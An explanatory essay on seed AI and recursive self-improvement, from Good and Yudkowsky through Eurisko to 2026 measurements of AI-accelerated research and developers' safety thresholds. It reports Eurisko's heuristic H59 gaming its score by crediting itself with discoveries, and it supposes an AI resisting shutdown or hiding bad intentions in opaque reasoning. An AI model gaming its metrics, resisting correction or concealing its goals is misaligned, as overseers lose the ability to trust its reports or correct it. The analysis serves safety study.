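# Seed AI and the timing of safety work before recursive self-improvement

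## What is a seed AI?

A seed AI is an initial AI system that can start a process of recursive self-improvement, in which it improves itself or builds a better system, and the result does the same more ably. Each new version is a successor, whether it is a rewrite of the old program or a newly trained one. The rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability is a takeoff. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years or longer. If the process can run quickly and largely without people, flaws in the seed AI may pass to all its successors. Much of the writing on the subject is therefore about timing and how much safety work people must finish before the process starts.

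### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out this proviso when they quote Good, but it appears in the fuller passage that Gizmodo reprinted. Even so, Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine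 early.

Researchers now split what Good called docility into two properties, alignment and corrigibility. An AI is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers, or people generally, intend. It is corrigible if it is willing to let its developers correct, retrain or shut it down. An AI can have one property without the other. If its goals are slightly wrong but it still accepts correction, its developers can recover from the mistake. An AI with good goals might resist a shutdown because it expects to do more good by running.

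In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) lists Turing, Marvin Minsky and John von Neumann as others who had ideas similar to Good's. Von Neumann argued that when machines build machines, the process degenerates below some critical level of complexity, but above that level each machine can produce others more complex and more capable than itself.

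Good's reasoning is weak at that threshold, because a machine able to build its equal is not necessarily able to improve without limit, as J. S. Hall observed, and the same goes for people. The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap with an explicit assumption, which Yampolskiy reports as the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI. An example with invented numbers shows why this assumption matters. If ability is treated, crudely, as a single quantity, and each version is 10 per cent more able than its designer, then after 50 rounds the last version is about 117 times as able as the first (1.1 to the power 50). If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, ability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many rounds follow. An explosion needs something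 like the first case, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee.

### Yudkowsky's term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, coined the term "seed AI" for the starting system. *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), an unfinished design document, included "The Art of Seed AIs" among several joking and half-joking titles for itself. In a mailing-list argument the next year, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term and described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology. He added that he was not worried about such a system becoming humanity's nemesis. His tone had changed by June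 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length treatment of how to make a seed AI benevolent, described the stakes as the future of humanity.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) named three design aims for a seed AI: self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. General intelligence was a precondition for all three. He argued that developers could not avoid the work of building intelligence by starting with an unintelligent core and letting it improve itself, because self-improvement becomes useful only when there is some intelligence to apply.

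He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI is itself a complex system and a weak AI understands complex systems poorly. A young seed AI could therefore work only on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures supplied by its programmers. If it speeds up one component, a later rise in its general ability may let it improve on that work, but this second improvement need not lead to a third. Yudkowsky expected such effects to be minor compared with the programmers' work while the AI had contributed to only a few small parts of itself.

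Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement by whether the improver itself changes. He classed human culture as weak self-improvement. It grows faster as it accumulates, because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, every gain can feed back into the intelligence that produced it. He knew of no natural process that works this way, so he did not use the history of culture to predict the speed of strong self-improvement. He thought it might be slower than exponential growth at first and faster later.

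### Learning, changing and improving

Almost any modern software changes in use, which can be mistaken for self-improvement. A spam filter, for example, learns by revising its estimates of which words are suspicious as users flag junk mail, but the procedure for revising those estimates stays exactly as the programmer wrote it. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, made a similar point about people in a 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky. He said that the brain modifies itself while its low-level learning algorithms stay fixed.

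A program can also rewrite its own code without improving. Some commercial software scrambles its code so that rivals cannot understand it, and some viruses do the same to escape detection. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification, which changes the program's text but not its underlying algorithm.

In his scheme, self-improvement makes the program better at its task, often over many rounds. His most instructive example is an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into a faster working program. Running it on its own source code might produce a compiler that is 20 per cent faster. A second pass might add 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. The gains stop because the faster compiler is no better at finding new optimisations than the slow one. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, have a similar limit, since they find the easy gains early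 and rarely find a fundamentally better method.

Recursive self-improvement requires a system that, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better", so that each version is better than the last at producing the next. A program that buys more memory runs better but doesn't meet this requirement, while one that engineers a faster kind of memory could. An AI would meet it by devising a better way of searching for learning algorithms, if its successor then used that method to find a still better one. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind. He also left open whether a system of any level can deliberately invent something more capable than itself, which he regarded as the field's fundamental problem.

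### Eurisko

Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, changed its own methods of improvement. Its creator, Douglas Lenat of Stanford, had earlier written AM, which rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics and then stopped finding anything new. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat traced AM's failure to its heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM kept opening up new fields but could not find new heuristics to suit them. Lenat wrote Eurisko to try to find new heuristics as well.

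Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, as a record with dozens of labelled fields and a score for its worth. One heuristic could therefore operate on another just as it would on a number or a spaceship. In one run, a rule that recommends generalising whatever has often succeeded selected a heuristic called H12. Another rule loosened H12's trigger condition by changing an "and" to an "or". The looser version was considered much more often but was relevant no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. After trials it kept two of them, including one that forbade changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and so became very slightly better at improving itself.

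Eurisko's famous success came in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet. Lenat's side entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then ran simulated battles, compared each winning fleet with the loser, and turned the differences into design rules, using about 1,300 hours of computer time. Most entrants at the 1981 American tournament brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but a new Eurisko fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won again in 1982.

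Lenat said he had gone through Eurisko's output each morning, weeding out bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent. Most of the discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

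Lenat's own scoring system had loopholes too. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, shot up to a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat was excited, and could not see what the rule was doing so well. Close monitoring gave the answer: whenever a new conjecture earned a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to stop, because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and so to any safeguard that Lenat might put there. In the end he set apart a small body of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. H59 needed neither intelligence nor anything like intent. A score was enough, together with rules free to alter whatever the score depended on. (Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. Eurisko happened to delete that one among the first.)

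Eurisko's self-modification went worst in its main control loop, which Lenat had made editable so that the program could improve it. Every attempt produced bugs. Modifying heuristics worked little better in the early years, when a typical piece ran to 60 lines of code and almost every mutation was useless or harmful. Mutation started to yield good rules only after Lenat's group had spent years adding specialised slots, which cut the average piece to 3 lines. Even so, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics for the mathematics it studied.

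After partly rebuilding AM and Eurisko, Ken Haase (1987) proposed in *Discovery Systems* a more general reason why such programs stall. A discovery program keeps going only if it can apply the same process to the new concepts it produces. AM's step from lists to numbers shows the failure. The heuristic responsible could recognise only a few built-in ways of grouping lists, and the resulting numbers had no structure for it to work on, so itworked only once. Later researchers hardly built on Eurisko's design. Yudkowsky thought this a waste, and guessed that the closed source code and the program's complexity had put them off. Judged by his three design aims, Eurisko had plenty of self-modification, a trace of recursive improvement, and almost no understanding of itself.

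### From editing code to training successors

The usual definition of a seed AI is still a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This wording comes from *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place. The definition fits Eurisko, whose abilities lay in lines of code, but it fits today's AI models badly. A language model is a neural network whose abilities lie in billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. The code that runs the network is short and holds little of the skill. An earlier version of the LessWrong entry included the caveat that self-modification might be much harder for neural networks.

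In the loop that people now discuss, each model helps build the next. A model writes training code, runs experiments, or produces and grades practice problems, and its developers use the results to train its successor. How much of this work AI already does is an empirical question. The process is still close to Good's argument, which required a machine to design better machines but not to edit itself. Good also expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Yampolskiy had a category for this mix of human and AI work, which he called indirect recursive self-improvement. In 2015 he hesitated to apply the word self-improvement to human scientists who build AI with ever better tools, since the scientists stay the same. That reason for hesitating becomes weaker as AI takes over more of the scientists' work.

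Several of the older arguments depend on the first picture, most clearly those about speed. A program that edits its own code can restart within minutes. Training a large successor takes weeks or months and many chips, so it is harder to see how a system would go from human level to superintelligence in the "days or hours" of Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because an AI might also find much more efficient training methods, or improve the software around a model without retraining it.

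Another such assumption, which Yudkowsky advised making for safety design, is that the AI will change itself rapidly, with no human input during the changes. At present, a company's staff decide what successor to train and whether to release it, which gives them a chance to stop and check, as long as they use it. Yudkowsky's default scenario also had a single seed AI, and a note added to his planning document *The Plan to Singularity* after July 2000 assigned its design to one private research team. Several large companies now compete, each running many copies of its models.

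Yudkowsky's 2001 assumptions about an AI's access to its own goals are the hardest to carry over to present neural networks. His list put "self-opaque neural nets", in which the AI lacks the skill to rewrite its goals, on the optimistic side. A cautious designer was to plan for an AI that understands its own goal system and can change it at will. The list also put human-readable thinking on the optimistic side and opaque thinking, in which an AI could probably hide bad intentions, on the cautious side. Present neural networks are easier than his cautious case on the first point, because a model cannot open its weights and edit a goal as a programmer edits a line of code. They are close to his cautious case on the second, because developers cannot reliably read a model's goals in its weights. Much like its developers, a model that helps to train its successor can shape what the new network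 learns from but cannot write goals into it directly.

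## Has recursive self-improvement already begun?

"Before self-improvement starts" is a usable deadline only if people agree on what counts as the start. On the loosest definition, self-improvement starts when AI noticeably speeds up the people who build it. A middle definition requires AI to do most of the steps while people choose the directions. The strictest requires an AI that designs and trains its successor unaided. By December 2026, the leading developers had met the loosest definition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had met the middle one in writing code, but not in research as a whole. There is no sign that anyone had met the strictest.

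Public statements that seem to conflict often rest on different definitions. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet". In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

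Self-improvement is recursive only if each model speeds up work on the next. Determining whether it has begun therefore requires measuring how much of that work AI does and whether progress has become faster as a result.

### Anthropic's evidence of June 2026

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The 80 per cent figure is probably an undercount, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes files that other software generated automatically. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

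Neither figure measures how well Claude does research, so Anthropic also reported two tests that come closer. In the first, the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

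The 52-fold speedup applies to the code used in the test and does not mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster. As Anthropic pointed out, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and the figure is useful for comparing models, or a model and a person, on the same code. The test also supplies the goal and the measure of success, which people still mostly provide in research.

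The other test measured how well models choose what to do next. Anthropic reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

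These percentages are much less impressive than they look, because all 129 human choices were selected for having room for improvement. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten human decisions has room for improvement. A model that beats the researcher on 64 per cent of those decisions and 20 per cent of the rest would do so on about 24 per cent of all decisions. The judge also knew only how the human's choice had turned out, because nobody tried the model's suggestion. And with 129 cases, chance alone could move each percentage by 8 or 9 points in either direction. The rise of 13 points is probably real, but it is too uncertain to extrapolate from with any confidence.

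Claude's record on whole tasks improved faster. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding problems that staff gave it reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model again judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected the work to take two to three days. Claude agents also designed every experiment in a safety research project that spring, while people chose the problem and the scoring. Anthropic said that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals.

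### Why lines of code overstate the gain

Anthropic called the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A wordy program has more lines than a concise one that does the same job. Many of the lines also belong to work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but no company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the labour saved is the wrong measure of its worth.

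The parts of the job that have not sped up also limit the overall gain. Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's week and becomes 8 times faster. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56 per cent, of the time, so the engineer does about 1.8 times as much. Even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when its engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it.

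However, the engineer in this example would merge only 1.8 times as much code, whereas Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much, which is a reason not to dismiss the figure altogether. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, asked what eightfold code would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025. On that assumption, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model that Kwa tried. One common model shows how such an answer can arise. In it, output depends on code raised to the power of one-third and on everything else raised to the power of two-thirds, so 8 times the code gives twice the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since many of Anthropic's staff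 thought that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and reached parity only around the middle of 2026.

Surveys also give large numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a strict reading of that answer, in which AI would have to help Anthropic as much as having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

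Part of the trouble is that people confuse speed with value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated a value gain of 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times for March 2025. The value gain probably did grow, even if people are poor judges of the amount. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) similarly found that a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and other flaws.

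### The measurements of autumn 2026

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company's own figures, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour by mid-August. Until June, agents had contributed less time than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices, and the number of experiments per experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025.

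Hours of agent time are a measure of use, much as lines of code are. OpenAI acknowledged that its supply of computing power had also grown, which by itself would allow more experiments. Its more telling figures concern what people still did. Over the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system. (Retelling has already improved on some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, but by OpenAI's account several had seen attendance fall and one had stopped.)

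Later in September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude was not leading most of the work, so the middle definition did not yet fit Anthropic's research as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

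These figures all describe activity inside a company. METR examined whether the models themselves were improving faster in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had in effect made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

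METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly 2 times as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". That finding is the best evidence that the strictest definition had still not been met in October.

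METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to take the explanation for it largely on trust.

There is another good explanation for the acceleration besides AI assistance. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Soon after the assessment appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. It trained these by large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) to work through problems at length. Nobody attributed that doubling to coding agents, because they were not good enough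 then. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it was late to get the same one-off benefit. The frontier is not moving at 4 times its original speed, as it should be if AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the earlier doubling.

The two explanations predict different curves. A new training method should steepen the line once, after which it stays straight, whereas AI assistance should keep steepening it as the assistants improve. Anthropic's line looked roughly straight to nostalgebraist on both sides of the break. Mowshowitz pointed to the unreleased models, which most outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup was at least 1.5 times in the September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later report. Including the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. The line may have been steepening, or a noisy estimate may have been settling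 as more data came in. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration since then to AI, but its reasons are redacted. The speedup at Anthropic is well supported, but AI's share of it is an informed guess based partly on evidence that could not be published.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be helping if it caused the doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and compute still does, then doubling the total to four units requires three from algorithms, so they must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments.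 If output grows with the square root of each, then doubling it with the same computing power takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra raised the labour estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

Cotra took this as a sign of very fast progress to come. But by the same arithmetic, anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work in one has reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling. Redwood Research doubted even a factor of 4 that spring. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

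### Where developers draw the line

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that name the abilities that would require extra precautions. As Cotra describes it, the version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more compute or other inputs. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic had written in a stock-market filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

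Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. METR's baseline period ran until October 2025, eight months after the first preview of Claude Code, so AI had probably already sped up part of the baseline. That would make METR's figure too low for Anthropic's purpose. But Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which may be higher than METR's average, and this would make the figure too high.

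The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" is full automation of AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The first covers AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past, without specifying how much faster. The second covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at comparable cost. METR's finding for Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test, and might or might not count as "substantially" faster under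 Google DeepMind's framework.

A different approach looks at how a system is set up. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a proposal from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson sets out to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An inspector could check a configuration on a given day, for instance by finding out whether a person must approve each training run, whereas a rate of progress takes months to measure. But a company could keep a person at every approval step and still see its research speed up tenfold.

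### Noticing a threshold before crossing it

Anthropic has already estimated how close it is to its threshold. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

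In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. The public had heard only that Anthropic was below the threshold, though Anthropic had seen that it was close.

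Outside forecasters did no better. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, had given a general warning that an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. CSET judged the existing indicators insufficient and noted that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

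Better access would help, but when a threshold depends on a rate, the rate has to persist for some months before anyone can measure it, whatever their access, and the models keep improving in the meantime. Anthropic's wording partly allows for this delay by counting a speedup that the company expects as well as one that it observes. The company can also change the wording, and its August risk report contained new, more detailed threshold definitions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, Mowshowitz considered the new definition for AI research acceptable, if harder to parse, but expected that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would move the threshold.

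A cautious developer could act earlier, once it can no longer rule out that its progress has doubled in speed. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9, so its upper end was about 1.5 times the estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, the upper end reaches 2 when the estimate is about 1.4. A company that wanted to be reasonably sure of acting before the doubling would therefore have to accept some false alarms and act at an estimate of 1.4, which was already METR's figure for all developers together.

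## Why might safety work have to be finished before self-improvement starts?

Developers may notice that self-improvement has begun only months after it does. A company that waits for clear evidence before it starts its safety work will therefore start late, but it does not follow that the work must be finished by then. The traditional argument for this stronger claim has four premises:

1. Takeoff becomes possible once computing power and programming skill reach a certain level, however much safety work people have done.
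2. Once the loop starts, it may leave little time.
3. A capable agent tends to preserve the goals it has.
4. Successors may inherit the flaws of the systems that build them.

If self-improvement is fast, people will not have time to do safety work once it has started. They may also be unable to repair the result afterwards if agents protect their goals and pass their flaws on to their successors.

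### When takeoff becomes possible

The premise that computing power and programming skill keep growing whether or not anyone works on safety goes back to Yudkowsky in 2001. Takeoff could therefore become possible while the safety work is half done. He thought an AI might pass the human level very quickly, partly because transistors switch much faster than neurons and an AI can add hardware. So he ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would eventually fail even if it worked well at first. This makes the safety work take longer, because a safeguard that works only on a weak system does not count as finished.

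Recent models of takeoff leave safety out in much the same way. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. Progress in their model depends on the labour of AI researchers and on computing power for experiments. They assumed that the company never pauses to let people understand new developments or make sure the AI is safe. The model can therefore estimate how fast a takeoff could go, but not whether anyone would allow it to go that fast.

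The premise's main weakness is that people still decide whether to start a takeoff once it becomes possible. But waiting works only if every project able to start one waits, and the number of such projects is growing. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the efficiency of AI software doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a training run that only the largest companies can afford today would need a sixteenth of the computing power in two years.

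Safety and capability also overlap, although the premise treats them as separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came largely from researchers interested in alignment. Forethought counts it among the advances that have made language models much more useful. Some safety work may therefore bring takeoff closer.

### How long the loop might take

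Suppose that the first cycle of self-improvement takes 12 months and that each later cycle takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. If q is below 1, even an unlimited number of cycles takes only 12/(1 − q) months in total, which is 24 months for q = 0.5 and 120 months for q = 0.9. To finish within that time, safety work that needs 36 months must start at least 12 months before the first cycle if q is 0.5. If q is 0.9, it can start at the same time as the first cycle and finish seven years before the cycles end. At q = 2/3, the cycles take exactly 36 months, so the work must start no later than the first cycle.

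These totals make the slow case look safer than it is, because the safety work has to be finished before AI becomes dangerous, which may happen long before the last cycle. If the third successor is the first dangerous one, there are 21 months for the work with q at 0.5 and about 33 months with q at 0.9. A 36-month project that starts with the first cycle is late in both cases.

Forethought used a toy example to explain what makes cycles shorter or longer. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before (q = 1.5), so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling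 takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. That makes q 0.75, and if it stayed there, the whole series of doublings would end after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists use the returns to research, r, for the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of quality also doubles the number of researchers, so each doubling takes q = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37 per cent less time.

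In this formula, q reaches 0.5 only if there are no diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells such a case, which the early AI theorist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. In it, AIs double computer speed after two years of research. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

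The length of the first cycle matters as much as q. The table gives the total time in months for all cycles, assuming each cycle doubles software quality.

| Returns to research (r) | q | First cycle 12 months | First cycle 4.5 months | First cycle 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 110 | 41 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 43 | 16 | 4 |
| No diminishing returns | 0.50 | 24 | 9 | 2 |

A recent estimate is that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Forethought guessed that the doubling time would be about a month when AI first takes over the research, because a company could run so many AI researchers at once. If the first cycle takes one month, 36 months of safety work would have to begin more than two years before self-improvement starts in every row of the table.

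### What the estimates support

Forethought gathered estimates of r from the history of several kinds of software. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought then raised its best guess for AI to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better training after the main run. But researchers had made this progress while their computing power was growing. Allowing for fixed hardware lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, which means a q from 2 to 0.7. On this evidence alone, the loop could either slow down or accelerate.

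Davidson and Houlden ran simulations with r between 0.4 and 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means a year's gains at recent rates from software and computing power together. They put the chances of the same gains within four months at 40 and 10 per cent respectively.

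The three-year figure depends less on r than it may seem. In the model, handing the research to AI immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Since software supplies about half of all progress, achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years at the old rate. At eight times that rate, it takes less than a year if the pace holds. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 should therefore still expect a year of very fast progress. Davidson and Houlden called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

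Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view using a different method in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Davidson and Daniel Eth, who worked together on the question in 2025. They averaged estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

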